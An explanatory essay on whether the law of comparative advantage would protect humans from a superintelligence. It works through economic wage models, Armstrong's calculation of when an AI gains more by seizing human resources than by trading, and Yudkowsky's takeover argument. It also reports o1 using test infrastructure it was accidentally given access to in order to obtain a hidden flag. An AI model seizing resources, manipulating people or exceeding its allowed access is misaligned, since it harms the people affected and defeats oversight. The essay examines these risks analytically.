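# Does comparative advantage protect humans from superintelligence? Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

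## What does the law of comparative advantage say, and what does it assume?

According to the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Economists have used it for two centuries to explain why productive countries buy from less productive ones, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence. The economist Noah Smith uses it in his blog post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (March 2024, republished with clarifications in 2026) to argue that people might keep well-paid work however good AI becomes, as long as something limits the supply of AI without also limiting people. A May 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib offers similar reassurance with the example of a weaver's workshop, where the master is faster at every task but the apprentice winds the bobbins because the master's time is worth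 more at the loom.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superintelligence, accepts the law but denies that it protects anyone. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, and than humanity as a whole, at nearly every task. In his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, first posted on Twitter, he grants that such an AI may well do better by trading with people than by not trading, but argues that it does not follow that trading is better for it than taking their land or sunlight.

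Whether AIs would respect people's property is a separate question from what people would earn if AIs did, but people often answer one with an argument about the other.

### Hotdogs and buns

Yudkowsky explains the law with an example before he objects to its use. Two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, make hotdogs and buns. Freedonians need 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvanians need 10 hours for either batch. A hotdog therefore takes 36 minutes in Freedonia and an hour in Sylvania, while a bun takes 16 minutes in Freedonia and 40 in Sylvania. Freedonia has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can produce each with fewer resources than Sylvania.

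Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a producer gives up by putting a resource to one use. In the 36 minutes that Freedonians take to make a hotdog, they could have made 2.25 buns. In the hour that Sylvanians take, they could have made only 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hotdogs, meaning that it can produce them at a lower opportunity cost than Freedonia, even though Sylvanians take longer to make them. Freedonia has a comparative advantage in buns, because making a bun means giving up four-ninths of a hotdog there and two-thirds in Sylvania.

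Now suppose that each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make them and Sylvania needs 50. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs. Freedonia then makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns in 45 hours. Each country still ends up with 30 of each, but works fewer hours. Economists use the term "gains from trade" for what each party has after exchange beyond what it would have had alone.

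Two buns per hotdog is only one possible rate. Sylvania will not accept fewer than 1.5 buns for a hotdog, because it can get 1.5 by baking them itself, and Freedonia will not pay more than 2.25 for the same reason. At any rate in between, both come out ahead. If Sylvania buys all its 30 buns from Freedonia, the working hours come out like this:

| Rate | Hotdogs paid for 30 buns | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania's hours |
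|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | none | 26 | 50 |
| 1.5 buns per hotdog | 20 | 22 | 50 |
| 2 buns per hotdog | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| 2.25 buns per hotdog | 13⅓ | 26 | 43⅓ |

The gain from trade comes entirely from the difference between the two opportunity costs, 1.5 and 2.25. If Freedonians were exactly a thousand times faster than Sylvanians at making both hotdogs and buns, the opportunity costs would be equal and neither side could gain by trading. Smith writes that everyone always has a comparative advantage at something. This is true except when there is an exact tie, which is unlikely in practice, but the advantage can be small, in which case the gain from trade is small too.

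### Ricardo's cloth and wine

David Ricardo, an English financier turned economist, gave the famous version of the example in *On Foreign Trade*, the seventh chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). A quantity of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal. A quantity of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at making both goods, but its lead is larger in wine. If England trades its cloth for Portugal's wine, England gets for 100 men's work wine that would have taken 120 men to make at home, and Portugal gets for 80 men's work cloth that would have taken 90. Retellings usually turn the men into hours and the quantities into one unit of each good, but the economist Morales Meoqui reads the four numbers as the labour behind the unspecified amounts the two countries traded.

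In this bargain, England gives the produce of 100 men for the produce of 80. Ricardo thought no such exchange could last between two people in the same country. If capital earned higher profits in Yorkshire than in London, it would move to Yorkshire until profits were equal. The exchange with Portugal can last because capital does not move easily between countries. Ricardo attributed this to the "fancied or real insecurity of capital" outside its owner's immediate control, and to people's reluctance to leave home and live under unfamiliar laws.

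Ricardo also considered what would happen if capital and labour could move freely between countries. English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would then benefit from moving English capital and labour to Portugal and making both the wine and the cloth there. Absolute advantage would decide where goods were produced. Ricardo assumed that the English clothworkers would move with the capital, and he did not discuss those who could not. That omission matters more for AI than it did for Portugal, because resources can move easily between human and AI uses. The owner of a power station, for example, can sell electricity to a town or to a data centre.

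A comparative advantage can also change. Ricardo imagines the English discovering a better way to make wine. A modest improvement ends the trade, and each country goes back to making its own wine and cloth. A large enough improvement reverses the trade, so that England makes all the wine and Portugal all the cloth.

### The assumptions

Krugman's *Ricardo's difficult idea* (1996) reduces the textbook model to two goods, two countries, one productive factor and perfect competition. Economists know a good deal about what happens when these simplifications fail. Krugman mentions imperfect competition and distorted labour markets among the reasons why gains from trade may be harder to achieve in practice. The conditions that matter most for superintelligence are mostly ones that a trade economist can leave unstated, because they were not in doubt between England and Portugal.

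The law of comparative advantage assumes that both parties go on existing. *The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff 2007) sets out the modern version, in which each country's supply of labour is fixed before trade begins and doesn't shrink however low wages fall. Yudkowsky objects that this treats labour as something that "just ontologically goes on existing", whereas real workers have to eat. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but it was no longer always profitable to pay for enough hay to keep them alive, and owners sent them to the glue factory.

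The fixed number of workers matters on the stronger side too. In Deardorff's model, extra workers in one country usually benefit the other country, because its goods then trade for more. If Freedonia grew, Sylvania could expect its hotdogs to trade closer to 2.25 buns. A growing population of AIs could benefit humans in the same way, with two qualifications. First, once Freedonia is so large that Sylvania cannot meet its demand for hotdogs, the rate settles at Freedonia's own opportunity cost. Deardorff notes that the larger country then neither gains nor loses from trade, so it could stop trading without loss. Second, labour is the only input in the model, so Freedonia's extra workers use up nothing that Sylvanians need, whereas AIs use electricity and land. With a second input that both sides need, the model is no longer Ricardo's, and growth on one side can raise the price of what the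 other side needs to live.

Each party must also own its resources and be free to refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a reply to Yudkowsky, treats this condition as central. When economists say trade makes both countries better off, they mean better off than each would be on its own, so each must be able to live on its own. A party's outside option is what it gets if it refuses to trade, which in Ricardo's model is living on its own production. The reply then describes a model by an evil twin of Ricardo, in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator should still put the Portuguese to work where their comparative advantage lies, since that yields the most wine and cloth. But their outside option is now death, and whether they benefit depends on what the dictator wants. Comparative advantage therefore still determines who should make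 what after a conquest, but it no longer guarantees that both sides benefit.

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an exchange economy in which a ranking of agents by strength replaces property rights. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. The strongest takes the best bundle of goods they are able to consume, and each weaker agent in turn chooses from what remains. Under standard assumptions the outcome is efficient: no one could have more of what they want without someone else having less. An efficient outcome therefore doesn't show that anyone consented to it. The weakest agent gets something only because the model limits how much each agent can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that without this limit, the strongest would get everything. The model also assumes that taking goods requires no effort or resources, which may or may not be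 true for a superintelligence.

Trade is worthwhile only if it takes less labor to carry out than it saves. At two buns per hotdog, Freedonia saves one hour on the deal. If negotiating, transporting and checking the hotdogs take Freedonians more than an hour, they will make their own. A better rate could make the deal worthwhile again, but Freedonia can save at most four hours, at 1.5 buns per hotdog, the lowest rate Sylvanians would accept. Deardorff describes a version of the model with many goods and transport costs, in which countries don't trade goods whose relative costs differ too little between them.

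Last, each side must be able to make something the other wants. If Freedonians stopped eating hotdogs, Sylvania would still have a comparative advantage in making them but couldn't sell them to Freedonia.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even if every assumption holds, the law does not determine how the parties split the gains. At one end of the range in the table, Freedonia saves four hours and Sylvania saves none. At the other end, Sylvania saves six hours and forty minutes and Freedonia saves none. Opportunity costs set the range, while supply, demand and bargaining power determine where in it the parties trade. Deardorff's result that a very large country gains nothing depends on that country's buyers competing with each other and bidding up the price of hotdogs. A sole buyer could push the price Sylvania receives down towards 1.5 buns. Even the optimistic Econlib essay acknowledges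 that the law does not specify how the benefits are distributed.

The law also doesn't guarantee an income that a person can live on. Suppose that Sylvanians need their 30 hotdogs and 30 buns to survive, and have only 40 hours of labour to give. They would need 50 hours alone and more than 43 if they traded at the best rate in the table, so they would starve even though trade helps them. A worker is in the same position if their wage is below the subsistence wage, the lowest on which they can stay alive. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a modelling paper on how AI might reorganise firms, includes the missing condition. In its model, people can stay cost-effective beside more capable AI if they accept wages that reflect their relative productivity and the price of computing power, and if those wages still cover their outside option. When AI firms of average human ability enter the larger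 of the paper's two simulated markets, all fourteen human workers keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30.

The law is even weaker evidence that there will be jobs at all. Saylor Academy's textbook lists full employment among the assumptions of the modern model, alongside free shipping and workers who can change industry at no cost, so anyone who uses the model to show that people will have work has assumed the conclusion. The law supports a narrower claim, that if people are working, own what they have and can refuse to trade, then trading with a more capable producer will not leave them worse off than they would be without trade.

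Finally, the theorem compares only trade and isolation. It leaves out seizure, which means taking another party's resources without its consent. Freedonia might gain an hour by buying Sylvania's hotdogs and much more by annexing Sylvania's farmland, and the labour figures for hotdogs and buns don't show which it would choose.

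## Why do some economists find it reassuring about AI, and how far does that go?

Smith thinks people might live very well on what they earn, even if AI does every task better, as long as AIs and their owners respect human property and pay the market price for any land, energy or labour they use. Other economists have modelled the same question, and in some of their models wages collapse.

### The typist and the doctor

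Smith starts with a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because he earns far more by spending his time on deals. The secretary has a job only because the venture capitalist's hours are limited. Smith calls this a producer-specific constraint, meaning a limit on one kind of producer but not the others. He argues that computing power is such a constraint for AI, because every use of AI requires it and the world's supply at any moment is limited, while human brains and muscles need none.

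In his example, an AI doctor using a certain amount of computing power can give a one-hour appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it on the patient would produce $1,000 less. The human doctor has nothing so valuable to do instead and should therefore see the patient. The pay could be good too. Smith writes that if AI raised income per person to $10 million, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

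Technologists often reply that computing power will become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith answers that the argument holds however abundant computing power becomes, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI. The opportunity cost of diverting AI from its best uses therefore keeps rising, "without limit".

Even in 2024, Smith claimed only that this outcome was possible. AI and people both need energy and land. If computing power could be increased just by adding energy, Smith accepts that "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He expects governments to step in before AI leaves people short of energy, but thinks they may not need to because chip factories are so hard to build. According to a rule of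 thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a new factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so Smith infers that something other than energy is limiting computing power.

The blogger Steve Newman challenged this in an email exchange with Smith, published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He argued that even if each new factory costs more, the world can keep building them, and if the next generation becomes too expensive, it can build more of the previous one. Smith agreed. Newman also asked why anyone who cared only about output would feed human workers when the same resources could go into chip factories and solar panels. Smith likened this to a textbook economy in which one person owns everything and everyone else starves. They agreed that people would have plenty of work if natural constraints limited AI or governments limited data centres' energy use. Otherwise,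 people would need a share of the wealth, unless there were still things that only humans could do.

Smith put this condition at the top when he republished the post in 2026. He now says the economic danger is more that AI will take too much land and energy than that it will take jobs, and that readers can treat the post as an argument for some legal limit on data centres.

### What a human could charge

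Smith's figures also show what happens without a limit. Five human appointments are worth as much as one by the AI, so a patient won't pay a human more than a fifth of the AI's price, or more than $200, the value of a human appointment. If AI firms compete, their price will be close to the cost of the computing power.

| Cost of computing power for one AI appointment | Most that a human doctor can charge |
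|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 |
| $10 | $2 |

The doctor's and the AI's skills are the same in every row. The table slightly favors the doctor, because it assumes that five mediocre appointments can replace one excellent one. A patient who wants a single diagnosis gains $990 by paying the AI $10, and would choose the AI even if the human doctor were free.

Smith would reply that the price will never fall to $10, because there will always be valuable engineering to do. But the price of computing power depends on the least valuable job that still uses it, and his example describes the most valuable one. Once there is enough computing power for all the $2,000 engineering, the next unit goes to something worth less. Demand has to grow as fast as supply to keep the price up, and the law of comparative advantage doesn't imply that demand will.

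The economist Pascual Restrepo derives this wage ceiling formally in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computing power grows without bound and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with enough computing power. In the long run, a worker earns at most the price of a unit of computing power multiplied by the number of units needed to replace their work. That price settles at a constant, whereas the technologists expect it to fall to zero and Smith expects it to rise forever. Better algorithms lower the ceiling by reducing the number of units needed. If an AI doctor came to need a tenth of the computing power, at the same price per unit, the most a human doctor could charge would also fall to a tenth.

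In Restrepo's model, people and AIs don't divide the work as Ricardo's England and Portugal did. If AIs did half of the essential tasks and people did the rest, the AI half would keep growing while the human half stood still and held back the economy. AIs therefore end up doing every essential task, and their costs set the pay of anyone working alongside them, much as Freedonia's costs did once it outgrew Sylvania. People may keep some inessential work, such as hospitality or crafts, to themselves, but it pays less than the ceiling set by AIs' costs, since otherwise AIs would take it over.

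In Restrepo's model, wages fall towards zero as a share of all income, but total wages are higher than in an economy without AI. His proof is that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so their labour cannot be worth less outside it. He notes that the proof fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy. The economist Seth Benzell makes this objection in a podcast with Andrey Fradkin, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* His example is that people might want to cut wood in a forest, but a powerful AI might need that wood first. Restrepo thinks AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, which would reduce the problem. In *Discussion*, a published response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that he compares full automation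 with none, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose from further automation.

The cause of a computing shortage therefore matters as much as the price of computing power. If energy is the only limit on computing power and an AI appointment uses one kilowatt-hour, a human doctor can charge at most the price of a fifth of a kilowatt-hour. Eight appointments a day would buy 1.6 kilowatt-hours, but a day's food contains about 2.3, not counting the energy used to grow it. A higher energy price wouldn't help, because it would raise the doctor's pay and the cost of living together. If the limit were instead a shortage of chip factories or a cap on data centres, computing power could be expensive while food and energy stayed cheap, and the doctor could live well. Smith's argument needs this second kind of shortage.

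### Models in which wages fall

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, thinks the shortage will eventually be of things that people need. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Each AGI counts as an extra worker. Machines and buildings can multiply along with the AGIs, but land can't, so each worker has less of it and adds less to output. How much wages fall depends on c, which measures how important land is. If c were 0.1, multiplying labour and capital a thousandfold would halve wages, and doubling A would cancel the loss.

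Barnett accepts that technology could win this race for many years but doubts that it can do so forever, because even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages hovered around subsistence because when wages fell lower, workers starved and the survivors then earned more. AGIs would remove that floor if they could work on less energy than a human needs. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses that he bases partly on the model, which doesn't produce probabilities. Benzell, by contrast, gives a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin gives 80%.

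Wages might also fall suddenly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and models machines taking over progressively harder ones. In the model, wages rise at first because machines are plentiful and the people who do the remaining tasks are scarce. Past a threshold, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone. Some people must then compete directly with machines, and a unit of labour earns only what a unit of capital earns.

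The threshold comes when the share of tasks machines can do reaches K/(K + L). With ten units of capital (K) for each unit of labour (L), that is about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example with these numbers, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. Rising wages early in automation would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

In their simulations, wages collapse if machines learn to do everything within 5 or 20 years, and rise forever if there are always enough tasks machines can't do. Scarce minerals worsen the outlook for wages, while AI that speeds up invention improves it. Smith discusses this paper in his post and takes some comfort that wages don't fall to zero.

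It is hard to say how low wages would go. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Phil Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh's calculation of a low final wage depends on which parameter they hold fixed, and that an equally reasonable choice could give a completely different answer. He also thinks people are too quick to conclude that nobody will hire them once a robot can do their job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. If a kilowatt-hour can produce that much, its price may rise to match. Smith makes a similar point.

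Whether it does depends on two things. One is whether robots are perfect substitutes for people, so that a robot can replace the same number of workers at any task. The other is returns to scale, meaning whether doubling all labour and capital doubles output, or yields less because something like land runs short. With plentiful robots and no change in the technology that makes people themselves more productive, Trammell gets these results:

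| Returns to scale | Robots are imperfect substitutes | Robots are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | unclear | wages fall |
| Constant | wages rise | unclear |
| Increasing | wages rise | wages rise |

Barnett commented that his own conditions are almost the same as those for the cell where wages fall. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Trammell notes that natural resources take only a small share of income today, so constant returns are a fairly good approximation for an economy not too different from the present one, but an economy with a thousand times as many workers would be very different. He also describes how wages could fall under constant returns, even if robots are imperfect substitutes for human workers. If machines that work alone become productive enough, owners will move their capital out of the tools people use and into those machines.

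### Horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but it didn't save their jobs. Charles Dillon's *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* cites Our World in Data figures showing that the world's horse population has fallen by 40% since 1890, and Europe's by 90%. Smith attributes the decline mainly to the urban land and human time that horses required, both of which became more valuable in other uses. He puts less weight on the cost of feed, since calories became cheaper.

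In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), who writes the blog *Maximum Progress*, argues that people are in a better position than horses were. He says engines beat horses by about the same factor at everything, and trade brings no gain when the factor is exactly the same. AI's lead over people is uneven. An AI might replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, which leaves people room to specialise. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology. And people own the AIs, so they can spend the proceeds on things that other people make.

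Tabarrok concedes that specialising raises what people produce without necessarily raising what they earn, because AI could make the same goods so abundant that their price collapses. Restrepo's ceiling also applies. However uneven AI's lead, nobody can charge more than it would cost to have an AI do the job, and for a superintelligence that could be very little even at its worst task. Tabarrok's stronger point is about ownership. Horses had no other income once their work lost its value, because they owned nothing, but a person with land or shares could live comfortably without a wage. Barnett likewise says his forecast is about wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, government support or charity.

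Séb Krier of Google DeepMind built a tool that works through the arithmetic of comparative advantage between humans and AIs. Dillon reports that Krier acknowledged, in a reply under his post, that comparative advantage isn't enough for people to flourish and that other mechanisms would be needed to ensure it. Dillon adds that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, although all of them have a comparative advantage in something. Dillon suggests a basic income, or giving the public a share of AI profits.

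### What stays scarce

Recent prices give Smith some support. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, even though the world now has far more computing power and better chips. Like Smith, he thinks this is because smarter models make computing power more valuable. Longer-term evidence counts against Smith's view. Trammell pessimistically interprets Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in chips, as meaning that the value of a given amount of computation has halved every 18 months. Korinek and Suh suggest that computing power may earn very high returns for a while, possibly a long while, until investors have built enough of it to bring its returns down to those on other capital.

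That could take longer if chips are becoming harder to improve. Thompson and colleagues show that microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have made up for much of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. People may keep physical work longer than desk work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adapts Restrepo's model to the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, often take a machine enormous amounts of computation. If physical tasks need enough computation, people can keep doing them for a long time, and indefinitely if computing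 power stops growing.

A shortage that holds AI back could also hurt consumers. For example, data centres and phones both need memory chips, so a shortage of them would limit AI but also make phones more expensive. Smith's argument needs a constraint that affects only AI, which this would not be, although more expensive phones would harm people much less than unaffordable food.

People will also remain scarce. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, where customers value a good or service partly because a human provided it. He told Patel about an experiment in which people offered much more for a one-off art print by a human than for one by an AI. When the print was one of 500, they offered much less for the human's work but the same amount for the AI's. Patients may well want a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis, whereas people who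 hired horse carts didn't care whether a horse was involved.

In the same interview, Trammell was less hopeful. An economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that once machines made yurts and yogurt cheap, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) adds that human company takes up the customer's time. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi and would not switch to a human driver even if the ride were free. In the essay's simplest models, wages rise, but it acknowledges that they could fall to zero.

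Another weakness, Patel pointed out, is that only people care whether a human made their coffee. People will spend some of their money on one another's services and some on goods from automated factories, but the factories have no reason to buy coffee from a human. The relational sector can pay good wages only while its customers have money to spend. If most income goes to the owners of machines and land, that depends on how much of the machines and land people still own.

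## Why does Yudkowsky think a superintelligence would take rather than trade?

The wage forecasts all assume that people keep what they own and that AIs pay for what they use. Yudkowsky drops that assumption. He wrote the original Twitter thread in 2024 to answer a claim he attributes to effective accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as they can. They say the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no need of Earth and would leave it alone. His argument against them has five premises:

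1. Some superintelligence will want as much energy as it can get, up to everything the Sun puts out.
2. It will not care whether people live.
3. Leaving Earth its sunlight would cost it a little energy.
4. People could not use that sunlight to make anything worth as much to the AI as the sunlight itself.
5. The AI could take the sunlight for less than the sunlight is worth to it.

If all five premises hold, the AI takes the sunlight and everyone on Earth dies. Comparative advantage matters only to whether people could pay for the sunlight. In the essay, Yudkowsky argues at length that some AI would want the energy, and more briefly that people couldn't pay for it. He assumes that the AI is indifferent to people and could seize the sunlight with little effort.

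### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence building a Dyson shell, a hypothetical layer of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures all its light. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a hole. Earth has a radius R of about 6,400 kilometres and orbits at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres, so the share of sunlight that falls on it is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

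πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same share of his fortune is about $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but that alone won't make him send it to a stranger.

The AI could have to give up more sunlight than this. Earth moves around the Sun, so if the collectors couldn't move out of the way, the AI would have to leave open the whole band of the shell between the Sun and Earth's orbit. That band would be at least 4 parts in 100,000 of the shell, equivalent to about $7 million of Arnault's money. The AI would also have to direct the shell's heat away from Earth. The argument holds either way, because it depends only on the AI having to give up something to spare Earth.

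### The cookie

Yudkowsky compares people buying the sunlight from a superintelligence to raising $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo cookie. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, he won't pay $77 if a shop sells cookies for less. The same limit applied to the human doctor's fee. A superintelligence will often be able to supply itself more cheaply than people can.

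The rest of Yudkowsky's argument depends on his next claim, that comparative advantage doesn't imply people could use $77 of sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could. He thinks it would be "rather odd" if they could. The AI would gain by leaving people the sunlight only if they sent back something worth more to it than whatever it could have made with that sunlight. The law of comparative advantage can't show whether they would, because it concerns how each party should use the resources it already has. Which party would get more out of a given resource is a matter of absolute advantage, which a superintelligence has almost by definition.

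### When seizure pays

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a numerical example of this in an earlier post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. In his example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person spent on one.

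Let V be the value to the AI of what it would seize, T the value of the trade it would give up by trying, C the cost of using force and p the chance of success. Seizure pays when

pV − C > T

Armstrong supposes that the person can make 100 videos a day and that the world will last only one day. The AI could make 50,000 videos with the person's million joules, so V is 50,000. Buying all 100 of the person's videos at two hamburgers each saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough to make 50 videos, so T is 50. If using force takes no resources, the AI can expect more videos from attempting seizure than from trading whenever its chance of success is better than 1 in 1,000.

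Armstrong's own figure is one chance in fifty thousand. At those odds the AI can expect to gain one video by force, so the attempt pays only if trade is worth less than one video. That could happen if the person drove a very hard bargain. They won't accept less than one hamburger for a video, because they could make the hamburger themselves with the same energy, and the AI won't pay more than four. The odds it needs depend on the rate between those limits:

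| Hamburgers per video | What the AI gains from a day's trade | Chance of success it needs if force is free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 videos | 1 in 667 |
| 2 | 50 videos | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 25 videos | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3.96 | 1 video | 1 in 50,000 |

The better the deal for the person, the less the AI loses by attacking. If the person would keep trading after a failed attack, the AI would lose nothing by trying, so any chance of success would make an attack worthwhile.

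A more capable AI would seize at an even lower chance of success. If it used a tenth of the energy for both goods, V would rise to 500,000 videos while T stayed at 50, and one chance in 10,000 would be enough. Armstrong adds that the AI would accept worse odds the longer the future it expected. This is true only if the AI loses something by using force. V and T grow in proportion over time, so their ratio doesn't change, but a one-off loss becomes smaller relative to them. If the AI had its original energy use and lost a million videos by using force, seizure could never beat trade within a day, but over 10,000 days it would do so at odds of about 1 in 333.

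Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people who already have some other protection, but gives no extra security to people who don't. He says countries seldom behave like his AI because most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader has to win over or rebuild. Captured energy, by contrast, is as useful as any other energy.

### Slow partners and better workers

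Yudkowsky returned to Ricardo's law in a November 2025 short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, an amateur chess player, loses badly to a visiting International Master, then proposes that they play as a team, since each must have strengths the other lacks. He later cites Ricardo's law as mathematical proof that the master should have agreed. Tessa, a younger woman, tells him that the master would need longer to explain a position to him than to solve it. She compares the offer to shipping sausages between Earth and Mars, where the rocket fuel would cost far more than the sausages. The master would also have to check Humman's answers by redoing the analysis himself.

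Costs like these reduce T, possibly to nothing. To an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person, a one-minute conversation would seem to last about 17 hours, but the AI could do other things while it waited, as the master does by playing several opponents at once. Chess is an unusually bad case for Humman because the whole job is thinking. Someone told to "clear that field" may do a week's work from three words of instruction. As talking to people became more burdensome, their advice could therefore stop being worth buying long before their physical labour did.

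Tessa separately worries that a superintelligence could build its own workers for physical labour, perhaps clones with athletes' bodies and the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, or entirely new organisms. People need to eat every day, can't stand much heat or radiation, work slowly and want wages. If ants could talk and follow instructions, she says, we would probably find jobs for them, but only because human engineers can't build "better ants that don't need paying". If an AI could build better workers than people, people would have little left to sell it, and the land and sunlight that keep them alive could support the new workers instead. T would fall and V would rise. The new workers would still need energy to build and run, so the argument holds only if they do more with that energy than people do.

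The idea is older than the story. In 2010, commenters on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, pointed out that an AI that could turn people into something more efficient would weigh trading with them against converting them, rather than against ignoring them. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, likewise object that gains from trade keep people alive only if AIs are unwilling or unable to replace them with a better trading partner. They add that an AI could ruin people without seizing anything, by talking them into a series of trades that each respected their property rights, until they had almost nothing left.

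### Horses could not refuse

Yudkowsky cites horses and Native Americans as examples of those Ricardo's law didn't protect. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, by the pseudonymous blogger Sherrinford, argues that the fate of horses doesn't count against the law because it never applied to them, since they didn't own themselves and couldn't refuse to work.

Sherrinford agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger, and the correction closes a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. If Yudkowsky is wrong about the sunlight, and people could make more with it than a superintelligence could, the AI would have a reason to keep them alive. But it would have no reason to pay them, because it could force them to work, as the dictator of England forced the Portuguese. Rereading the post a year later, Sherrinford still thought that the conditions for mutual benefit probably wouldn't hold between people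 and a superintelligence. Anyone who cites Ricardo as reassurance therefore has to explain why people would be able to refuse.

### Would it want all the sunlight?

Yudkowsky argues that AI companies would not settle for a superintelligence that was content with a few gigawatts. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Some people stop working once they have made a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. Similarly, one ambitious superintelligence is enough to take the sunlight, unless the less ambitious ones stop it.

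He also argues that training an AI on hard problems makes it relentless. His example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a bug had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found that the testers had accidentally given it access to the software that managed their test machines. It used that software to start a fresh copy of the program with a command that printed the hidden text. The episode is good evidence that training can produce persistence nobody planned. It is weaker evidence that training makes an AI want more than its task requires, because everything o1 did served a task that someone had set.

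Yudkowsky's other example is Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. He says one could build a version that gave up a few pawns once it was certain to win, but that this version would be no simpler. A reader offered HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, as a counterexample. Its developers trained it only to win, and once its victory is certain it often dawdles. They tried penalising long games, but this either made no difference or made it play worse. So training doesn't always produce an AI that takes whatever it can. But HexHex dawdles because a slow win counts as much as a quick one, whereas an AI that can always use more energy would lose some by letting sunlight reach Earth.

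Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would keep goals that a limited amount of energy could satisfy. An AI that wants only a good enough result might build a successor that wants the best possible one, since that would also produce a good enough result. Similarly, he suggests, a lazy agent may find that creating hard-working servants takes the least effort. This shows only that a modest AI could build an ambitious successor, because a modest successor might satisfy it equally well. Yudkowsky also expects training to produce goals with many parts, and if even one part has no limit, more energy is always useful.

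### Would a little kindness be enough?

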